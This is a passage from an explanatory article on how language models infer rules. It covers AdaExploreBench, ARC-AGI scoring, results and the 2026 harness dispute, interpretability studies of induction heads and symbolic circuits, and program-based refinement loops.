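After the rule changed, the six models that had been doing clearly better than chance lost an average of 27 points on the next batch. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36% of the episodes where this could be checked, the model described the same rule before and after the change. Models were better at noticing that a new field mattered than at noticing that a familiar field's effect had reversed.

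Repeating a test wasted a turn in WILT because the rule never changed, but in AdaExploreBench, where the rule does change, it directly checks whether an earlier conclusion still holds. After the change, Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated about ten of its earlier cases per episode, while GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash repeated 16 but was worse than Gemini at identifying what had changed.

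## What do the ARC-AGI results show?

The three ARC-AGI benchmarks include both kinds of test described so far. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model receives the observations and makes a case prediction, as in MIRAGE. In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to collect the observations itself, as in FalsifyBench. The ARC Prize Foundation runs all three and has tested most of the leading models, so the scores also show how quickly models have improved.

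### One puzzle in three forms

Here is an invented puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI-1. Each input is a black grid with the outlines of grey boxes, some closed and some with a gap in one side. In the first example, the input has a small closed box and a large box with a gap, and in the output the small box is filled with blue. "Fill the smallest box" and "fill the closed boxes" both fit. In the second example, two closed boxes of different sizes are filled with blue, so only the second rule fits both examples. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce the whole output grid.

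François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation, introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Its grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and every puzzle has its own rule. According to the foundation's technical report on the third benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object or the difference between inside and outside.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format, but the solver must combine several rules or work out what a symbol stands for. In the box puzzle, a coloured key in the corner might show which colour goes into boxes of each size. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that untrained people can solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

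ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games. If the box puzzle were one of them, one key might slide a loose piece of wall and a click might pour paint. The player would have to work out, without being told, that paint leaks through gaps and that the level ends when every box is full. The real games use a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours, and the player has at most five keys, an undo action and a click. The model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

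Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The first level is easy enough that a player may win it by luck. The designers ran up to a million random actions on the other levels to make sure that a player wouldn't win those by luck too. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The private games are harder and deliberately different, so practising on the public ones should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

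### How ARC-AGI-3 compares a model with people

Finishing a level isn't enough for a good score, because the benchmark also counts actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the level's score is

min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 100 gets a score of (10/100)², or 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

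Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts once, the second twice and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. The fourth level scores (1/2)² = 0.25, so the game scores

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 7/15, or about 47%

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115% as the maximum for one level, but the printed formula squares the 1.15, which allows 132%. Either way, a fast level can make up for a slow one, so a total near 100% doesn't mean the model matched people on every level.

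Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one. The average person would score well below 100%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

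To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as humans did. Finishing the level at that pace would score only 4%, so the foundation considers the loss negligible. But a model that explores slowly at first also never reaches the later levels, which count for more and where its exploration might have helped.

### The grid puzzles: from 3% to 96% in 18 months

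For years, language models did worse on ARC-AGI-1 than programs that tried many combinations of hand-written operations. One such program won the first competition in 2020 with about 20%, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that basic brute-force search could have reached 49% even then. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, o3, which OpenAI had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

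Scores were low again at first on ARC-AGI-2. The paper that introduced the benchmark in May 2025 reported a score of 3% for o3. ARC Prize (2025) reported that by December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and the company Poetiq had reached 54% with a system that repeatedly revises Gemini 3 Pro's answers. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026, GPT-6 at 95.0% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November. The test has 120 puzzles, so 95.8% is 115 puzzles, one more than 95.0%.

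Ten entries in the same list, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They may all have failed the same one or two puzzles. If so, the errors could come from an ambiguous puzzle as easily as from a shared weakness. The list doesn't break the scores down by puzzle, so it can't be used to check this.

### The games: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

A model's harness is the software around it, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can run during a test. The foundation now uses two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. The table gives percentage scores on the private games.

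| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | — |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The scores from March are very low even for a strict scoring system. A model that finished only the first level of one in every 13 games, at human speed, would score about 0.5%. Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models tested at launch.

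Models that do well on the grid puzzles can still do poorly on the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. Two later models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, had similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%) but very different ones on ARC-AGI-3 (72.4% and 2.6%). ARC Prize doesn't say which harness was used for each score, so part of that gap may be due to differences in the harness. Still, the games require abilities that the grid puzzles don't, such as choosing what to try, working out the goal and remembering what happened a hundred moves ago.

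### What went wrong in May 2026

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs to find out why two strong models failed almost completely. The foundation wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, then had a person check the findings.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out how it could help. In one game, the player must turn and dip a bucket so that the paint reproduces a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified a key that turned the bucket by its fourth step and another that poured paint by its sixth. It never combined these findings into a strategy, and it scored 0%.

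The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and used its moves to test that guess. The model that read base-9 sums as "add 10" made a similar mistake.

In other runs, a model completed a level using a wrong rule. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the false rule that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. A wrong rule like this could also pass a grid puzzle with a single test input, as some unintended rules did in ConceptARC.

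Even when a model discovered a correct rule, it didn't always stick with it. In a game about mirrored movement, Opus understood the reflection by its fourth step and cleared the first level. The second level required discovering that the mirror line could move. Opus found this after more than 200 steps, but then turned to invented rules about punching holes.

The two models tended to fail differently. Opus settled on a theory early and acted on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In the mirror game, it identified the reflection and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

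GPT-5.5's switching between theories is harder to interpret than Opus's tendency to stick with one. The model didn't return its reasoning in ordinary tests, so the foundation ran it in a separate mode that asked it to describe its thinking, and these runs may not be typical. The harness may also have contributed to the switching. If a model loses its private reasoning after every move, it has to interpret the game again each time, which could lead it to new theories.

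### The notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote

By July, some models were describing the games much more precisely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra, wrote its own equations for reflections, and solved five games that no model had solved before.

In September, ARC Prize observed something similar in GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote down how a game worked as logical rules and invented a compact shorthand for its plans and the state of play. One note begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which gives the current level and the direction of a rotating part. It then lists the lengths of the moving parts. Astra also recorded exactly which control performed each operation, the step that Opus 4.7 had missed with the bucket. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96%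 of the levels.

ARC-AGI doesn't require models to state a rule, so these notes are the closest thing it has to a rule statement. They also seem to matter for the result, because on the standard harness they are all that a model keeps of its earlier thinking. A model that plays well for hundreds of moves must therefore have put what it learned into them. But the foundation selected the examples and doesn't report how often the notes were correct, so they don't show how often Astra had the right rule when it won.

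The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models who has argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, was impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he writes that the open question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

### The dispute over the harness

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI argued that the foundation's harness had hidden much of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. The harness discarded the private reasoning after every action, leaving the model with a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

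OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised old material when the record grew too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI says the model stopped working out the game from scratch on every move and began to follow consistent strategies.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* unfairly compares Sol's new 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The two models played different games, because OpenAI used the public set and the foundation takes its official scores from the harder private set. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

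The foundation gave every model the same plain harness so that differences in scores would come from the models, and because people who build a harness can put their own understanding of the games into it. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to write harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one version of a game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

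OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain nothing about the games. Chollet accepted this in his reply. He rejected any harness designed for the benchmark, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He recognised that scores would be harder to compare if each company used its own settings, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clear. Since September, the foundation has published scores from both harnesses.

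OpenAI has the better case if the question is whether a model can infer the rules of a game. Human testers don't forget their reasoning after each move. A harness that erases a model's reasoning also measures how well the model writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but not the same as induction. The standard harness is still the better way to compare different companies' models, and the choice of harness can change their ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, at 81.2% to 70.3%. In ARC Prize's list, which gives each model's higher score, Astra leads by 100% to 97.7%.

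Memory seems to have helped Astra more than longer reasoning did. On the standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, the same change made almost no difference because the model already scored 98.4%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from keeping a usable history of the game.

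The Next Web also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large improvement and can't be explained by a change of harness.

### The 2026 competition

The foundation also runs competitions, in which entries work offline on limited hardware and can't use a company's largest models. The target for ARC-AGI-2 was 85% on a fully private set of puzzles, and the 2025 winner scored 24%.

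Four teams passed the target in the 2026 results, which the foundation released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, according to Faisal and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Tufa Labs came second and won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but the grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who give a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and let it search the record with code, won the first prize for papers.

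Chen's score is a few points below GPT-6.2 Astra's, but it may be more surprising because the computing budget was so small. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, competition entries have $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents a puzzle. Poetiq's 54% a year earlier cost about $30 a puzzle. But entrants build their systems specifically for these puzzles, so the result is weaker evidence of general ability than a general-purpose model's score.

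### What near-ceiling scores establish

The best models of late 2026 can infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples, and they can also infer rules by trying actions in a game whose goal they haven't been told. The official puzzles and games are private, so the models are very unlikely to have recalled the answers. Claims that language models can't do induction are wrong about these models on this kind of problem. Those claims often rest on tests of models from 2023 to 2025.

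The games are better evidence of inductive reasoning than the grid puzzles. A grid puzzle tests a rule on very few new inputs, whereas a game requires the player to use the same rule for many moves and again on harder levels. Opus 4.7's teleporting theory held on one level and failed on the next. A model that finishes nearly every game in fewer moves than most people must have got most of the rules right, or at least right enough to predict what its moves would do.

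It is less clear how much of the models' success comes from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar grid puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Gemini's use of the colour code suggested knowledge-dependent overfitting, which the foundation believes comes from something like this process. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* goes further and says that companies now tune their systems to ARC's logic.

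The private games guard against this better because they have little in common with the public ones. However, a developer could also train a model on many invented games. The foundation says it reports only on systems not specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but an outside tester cannot reliably check this for a commercial model.

Some of the puzzles can be solved without a large model or much general knowledge. One entry in the 2026 competition, with 76 million parameters and no earlier training, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Nicky Case and Nora Danger, 2026) describes a program that searches for short rules without using a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for about $0.000035 each. A low or middling score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence of human-like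 reasoning, though a score above 90% is much harder to reach with such methods.

Models and people also differ in cost. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if the test covered all 55 games in the set that the foundation uses for commercial models. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 a game. Astra needed fewer moves than people did but cost about 16 times as much per game. The scoring formula counts only moves, so cost doesn't affect the score.

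ARC-AGI also doesn't test whether a model can find a rule that has exceptions or infer one from faulty data. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, no observation is wrong, and each game is designed so that people can work it out.

Success at the ARC-AGI-3 games doesn't seem to carry over completely to other kinds of exploration. On AdaExploreBench, where the rules change without warning, Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better than GPT-6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35%, while GPT-6.1 Sol, released a few weeks after GPT-6 Sol, scored 96%. The comparison is inexact because the two Sol models aren't identical and the harnesses may differ.

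The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. The new benchmark will focus on tasks that require new ideas, whereas every task in the first three had a rule that someone had hidden for the solver to find.

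## What happens inside a model when it picks up a rule?

GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are its own account of the rules, and a model's account may not match how it produces its answers. Researchers can test how a model produces its answers more directly by changing its internal activity while it works. This requires access to the weights, so nearly all these experiments use open models. Most of the models are small, and the rules are very simple.

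### Attention heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. Parts called attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head gives every earlier token a weight and brings in information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers with 8 heads each, or 208 in total.

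A head may be active when the model answers correctly without causing the answer, so researchers test its role with two kinds of intervention. In ablation, they switch a head off, for example by setting its output to zero. If the model then fails, it needed that head. In patching, they copy a head's output from one prompt into the model's run on another. Suppose the right answer is "cat" for one prompt and "dog" for the other. If copying a head's output from the "dog" prompt into the run on the "cat" prompt changes the model's answer to "dog", that head carries information that decides between the two answers.

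### Induction heads

If "Priya Raman" appears in a text and "Priya" appears again later, an induction head makes "Raman" more likely to come next. In general, it continues the sequence A, B, …, A with B.

This takes two attention heads. The first, in an earlier layer, marks each token with the token before it, so "Raman" is marked as coming after "Priya". When "Priya" appears again, the second head, which is the induction head itself, uses that mark to give most weight to "Raman" and raises the probability that "Raman" comes next.

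*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains the name "induction head" as an analogy with inductive reasoning, because the head predicts that what followed a token before will follow it again. But the head doesn't infer a general rule. It applies one fixed procedure to any prompt and copies what came next, which is closer to neighbour-based answering than to finding a rule.

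Olsson and colleagues also proposed that looser versions of these heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. They found that induction heads form early in training, at the same time as models become much better at using context. Switching the heads off greatly reduced this ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

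*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar ablation on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

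### Learning from examples without much copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model has to become good at copying before it can learn other things from a prompt. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. In training one of them, they ignored errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted. These tokens made up about 32% of the text, and ignoring errors on them gave the model little reason to learn to copy.

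After 5,000 training steps, this model correctly continued 13% of repeated random sequences, compared with 94% for the ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

They then gave the models 34 tasks they call "abstractive", where the answer isn't in the prompt. For example, the correct completion of "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo". The model trained not to copy averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%, so this kind of in-context learning doesn't seem to depend on strong copying.

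In some tasks, the right answer can appear in one of the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the model trained not to copy scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. This version of the test favours the model trained not to copy, because copying an answer from the prompt is always wrong. On three tasks about whole sentences, the change lowered the ordinary model's score from 39.2% to 4.7%, so it had probably been choosing among the answers already in the prompt.

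Both models scored low overall, and many of the tasks rely on recall. A model that answers "Cairo" learned the capital of Egypt in training, and the examples only have to show that the question is about capitals.

### Function vectors

A function vector is an internal signal that represents a task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted these vectors from several models, including GPT-J. They gave GPT-J many prompts with examples of one task, such as finding the opposite of a word, and recorded each attention head's average output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer showed any task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. For some heads, this made the right answer much more likely. They added together the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect across many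 tasks to get the function vector.

When Todd and colleagues added the vector to prompts without examples, GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only questions the model could answer when it had ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it gave the opposite of x 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

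The vector had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it starts a task and the layers after it carry the task out. The six tasks were opposites, capitalization, capital cities, French translations, past tenses and plurals, all of which a model can learn in training. In these cases, the vector selects a familiar rule, and the experiments don't show that it can carry a new one.

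### A circuit for two abstract rules

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used rules that apply to arbitrary words, so knowing facts about the words wouldn't help. In the ABA rule, the third word repeats the first, and in the ABB rule, it repeats the second. For example, after "lamp river lamp" and "stone tax stone", the model has to complete "glove moon" with "glove". An ordinary induction head doesn't help here because "moon" hasn't appeared before. With two examples, Llama 3 70B was right 95% of the time.

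They found three groups of heads that work one after another:

1. Symbol abstraction heads match the third word of each example with an earlier word and record its position. In "lamp river lamp", they record "same as the first".
2. Symbolic induction heads use these records at the end of the prompt to predict that the next word will also be "same as the first".
3. Retrieval heads bring in the word at that position in the unfinished example, which is "glove".

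The researchers checked that the first two groups carry positions rather than words by comparing prompts such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp", which end in the same word but follow different rules. When they patched the heads' outputs from one prompt into the other, the model shifted toward the answer that the source prompt's rule would give. The model also needed all three groups. As the researchers ablated, or switched off, the heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all the heads in a control set to get the same effect.

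The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the scores for the two roles had a correlation of only 0.13. The symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the scores for producing function vectors, so a function vector may be the output of this second stage.

The heads' outputs also retained some information about the particular words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues suggest that this may be why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on a problem's content as well as its structure.

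### What extra examples add

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed the same three stages in smaller models as the number of examples increased. On ABA, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy rose from 17% after one example to 93% after four and 99% after ten. Mostly the same heads were involved throughout, but their effect on the answer grew by up to eight times.

Wessel then patched activity from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. The table shows Gemma's percentage accuracy on ABA.

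| Activity patched in | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 1 |
| Induction stage, from a prompt with matching words | 71 | 31 |
| Induction stage, from a prompt with different words | 54 | 23 |
| Retrieval stage | 67 | 18 |
| All available stages | 88 | 56 |
| Random other heads | 9 | 0.5 |

A prompt with no examples has no third word for the abstraction heads to work on, so Wessel patched only the other two stages. Given the same pair of words, the model then produced the first word if the patched activity came from an ABA prompt and the second if it came from an ABB prompt.

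Only part of the rise from 17% to 88% comes from transplanting a rule. Retrieval heads carry the answer word, and patching them alone raised accuracy to 67%. The row for different words is better evidence of a transplanted rule, because the patched activity there can't contain the answer but still raised accuracy to 54%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the induction stage raised accuracy from 60% to 83% whether or not the words matched.

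Wessel infers that the mechanism for following these rules is in the weights before the model sees any examples, and that the examples strengthen the signal passing through it. The first part must be true in some sense, because reading a prompt doesn't change the weights. The more informative finding is that the model uses largely the same heads after one example as after ten, instead of switching to another method. A single example is enough to tell ABA from ABB, so Gemma's low score after one example can't come from a lack of evidence about which of the two rules applies, although the model may not yet treat the words as a pattern at all.

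Function vectors had a similar effect. When Wessel multiplied one by 25 and added it to prompts without examples, Gemma's accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%. With the retrieval heads switched off, it rose to only 13%, so the retrieval stage is needed to turn the signal into an answer. At its original strength, the vector raised accuracy to only 2%. The retrieval stage can use a strong signal, but the model may never produce one that strong by itself.

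### The same accuracy without the rule

A network can also solve ABA and ABB problems without representing the rules. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on these problems. In some versions, certain words appeared only in the A role during training and others only in the B role, so a network could learn which words belonged in each role. Even when every word had a fixed role, the networks scored near the maximum on new problems of the same kind.

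Researchers tested whether a network was using the rule by replacing its internal signal for one role with the signal for the other. After the swap, the network gave the opposite rule's answer 98% of the time if words could take either role in training, but almost never if every word had a fixed role.

Networks trained on only 100 different words rarely passed this test when they first became accurate, but their results improved sharply after much more training. Even networks without attention heads passed it when their training was varied enough. But Li and Webb reproduced only the abstraction stage of the circuit. Their networks used a different method from Llama's to complete the task, so how the later stages develop is still unknown.

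### Copying an ending or combining two

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying the nearest example and applying the rule give different answers. The model sees invented words whose endings depend on size and number:

| Description | Word |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
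| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

The ending for "big" is "-or" and the ending for "many" is "-nak", so the rule gives "wug-or-nak". The nearest example is "big one zud", and copying its endings gives "wug-or-um". Every prompt has new words and endings, so the model can't recall them from training.

The researchers measure a model's preference as

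P(copy) = p(wug-or-um) / (p(wug-or-um) + p(wug-or-nak))

where p is the probability the model gives to each form. If it gives 3% to the copied form and 1% to the correct one, P(copy) is 0.75. The table shows some of the 17 models they tested. The third column shows how often the correct form was the most probable of four candidates, and the last shows how often the model wrote it without being given any candidates.

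| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first (%) | Correct form written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 3 | 1 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7 | 3 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11 | 1 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.16 | 79 | 33 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 34 | 6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86 | 43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100 | 93 |

Larger OLMo-2 and Qwen3 models copied less, but size alone doesn't explain the results. Pythia 12B mostly preferred the copied form, while Qwen3 1.7B, about a seventh of its size, preferred the correct one. Pythia 12B also copied more than Pythia 2.8B. A model can prefer the correct form and still fail to produce it. OLMo-2 13B ranked the correct form first in 79% of prompts, but when it had to write the word, it usually stopped after one ending.

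Yang, Guo and colleagues tracked the change as OLMo-2 7B trained. At each stage, they blocked the model's attention either to the nearest example's conflicting ending ("-um") or to the requested number ("many"). Blocking the ending affected the model's preference more early in training, but blocking the number had the larger effect by the time the model had trained on 630 billion tokens, when P(copy) was close to one half.

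The correct form still ranked first less often than the 25% expected by chance with four candidates. Its rate rose above 25% at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the correct form for at least 15% of prompts at about 3.6 trillion. A test that counted only correct answers would have missed the earlier change in how the model used the prompt. Two other training runs, OLMo-3 and Comma, clearly followed the same order, but 11 of the 16 runs never passed the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

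In a 360-million-parameter model, the researchers used extra training to suppress ten heads that favoured the copied form. The heads almost stopped attending to the conflicting ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form, so copying wasn't simply hiding an ability to combine the endings.

Models sometimes learn general patterns before particular cases, though. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) followed how GPT-2 small learned verbs during training. The model distinguished verbs of giving from verbs of motion before it learned differences between individual verbs in each group. In two other groups, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. But GPT-2 learned these groups by updating its weights on a large amount of text, not from examples in a prompt.

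### Which parts of a concept models recover

Even when a model uses the prompt well, the rule it states may be right in some parts and wrong in others. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) scored the parts separately. Each item had seven or eight attributes with the values low, medium or high, and only a few of them mattered. A rule might require, for example, that attribute 2 is high and attribute 5 is low or medium. Other rules required at least one of several conditions, or at least a certain number of them. The researchers gave 100 or 200 labelled items to four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and checked that only one rule of the given form fitted all the items.

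The models classified 67% to 83% of new items correctly. The rules they stated were right for only 50% to 63% of the same items, and guessing would give 50%. No model ever listed exactly the attributes that mattered. On average they listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes, nearly the full set. They also tended to allow too many values for each attribute.

Liu and colleagues then gave the models parts of the answer. When the concept required every condition to hold, telling a model which attributes were relevant was enough for it to state the whole concept in 19% to 84% of cases. This hint never helped when only one condition had to hold.

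Giving the models both the attributes and their allowed values raised success to at least 81% on these two kinds of concept, but those hints contain the entire answer. Adding one wrong value for each attribute lowered scores in 11 of 12 comparisons, often to below 40%. The labelled items contradicted the wrong values, so the models were probably repeating the hints without checking them.

Training can also improve one ability without improving the other. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B only to state concepts, its success at stating them rose from 0 to 96%, but its accuracy on new items fell from 64% to 50%. Training on both tasks brought the scores to 97% and 98%. The study doesn't examine the models' internal activity, so it doesn't show how the untrained models made their correct predictions. With 100 or more labelled items in the prompt, they could have made many of them by comparing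 new items with similar labelled ones.

### Do the same mechanisms handle other rules?

Wessel also examined Gemma on puzzles such as "a b c becomes a b d, so what does d e f become?" The same heads led the induction and retrieval stages as for ABA and ABB, but different heads led the abstraction stage. Wessel didn't repeat the patching experiments on these puzzles. In ABA and ABB, the answer is always a word already in the prompt, so the circuit only has to copy the right word. It couldn't solve a puzzle like "B+C" in MIRAGE without other parts that do the addition.

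Learning one kind of rule also doesn't guarantee progress on others. Yang, Guo and colleagues further trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text that was 3% exercises like the "wug" task. Its P(copy) fell from 0.82 to nearly zero, and it learned to write the correct form almost every time. They trained five larger models on similar exercises, and all reached or came close to a perfect score on the task. But none improved reliably on two other tests of combining rules, and some got worse.

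The experiments on internal activity use models with up to 70 billion parameters, and most of these models have fewer than 15 billion. The experiments also study answers that a model gives immediately, whereas the strongest models of late 2026 usually reason at length first. Those models may still use heads like these at each step, but no circuit found so far explains how a model arrives at an unfamiliar rule over hundreds of steps.

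## What makes models better at finding rules?

Researchers can improve a model's results without knowing which attention heads it uses. They can leave the model unchanged and build software that tests its guesses or chooses what the model observes next, or they can train the model further.

### Writing the rule as a program

In the most common method, the model writes each hypothesis as a program. A computer runs the program on the observations, and the model fixes the program if it gets any observation wrong. Qiu and colleagues used a loop like this with GPT-4 in 2023.

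Take the user who wants names rewritten as surname and initial, and suppose the observations are

Ada Lovelace → Lovelace A

Alan Turing → Turing A

Grace Hopper → Hopper G

The model's first program takes the second word and adds "A". It gets the first two names right but turns the third into "Hopper A". After seeing the error, the model writes a second program:

```
def f(name):
    words = name.split()
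    return words[1] + " " + words[0][0]
```

Python counts from 0, so this takes the second word and the first letter of the first word. It fits all three observations, so the loop stops. But it turns "Mary Ann Evans" into "Ann M". Every name so far had two words, so the second word was always the last word. Taking the last word instead would fix this case, but it would turn "Vincent van Gogh" into "Gogh V", and the user may have wanted "van Gogh V".

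Trying more programs raises the chance of finding the right one, but it also raises the chance that a wrong one fits the observations by luck. Suppose one wrong program in 1,000 fits all the observations. If 500 wrong programs are tried independently, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The search therefore needs a way to choose among the programs that fit, such as preferring short ones or holding back an observation as a final test.

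### Refinement loops in ARC Prize 2025

Chollet and colleagues called the "refinement loop" the defining theme of the 2025 ARC competition. In this loop, a system works on one puzzle at a time and repeatedly revises a candidate solution, guided by a score. For the grid puzzles, the score is usually how well the candidate reproduces the example outputs.

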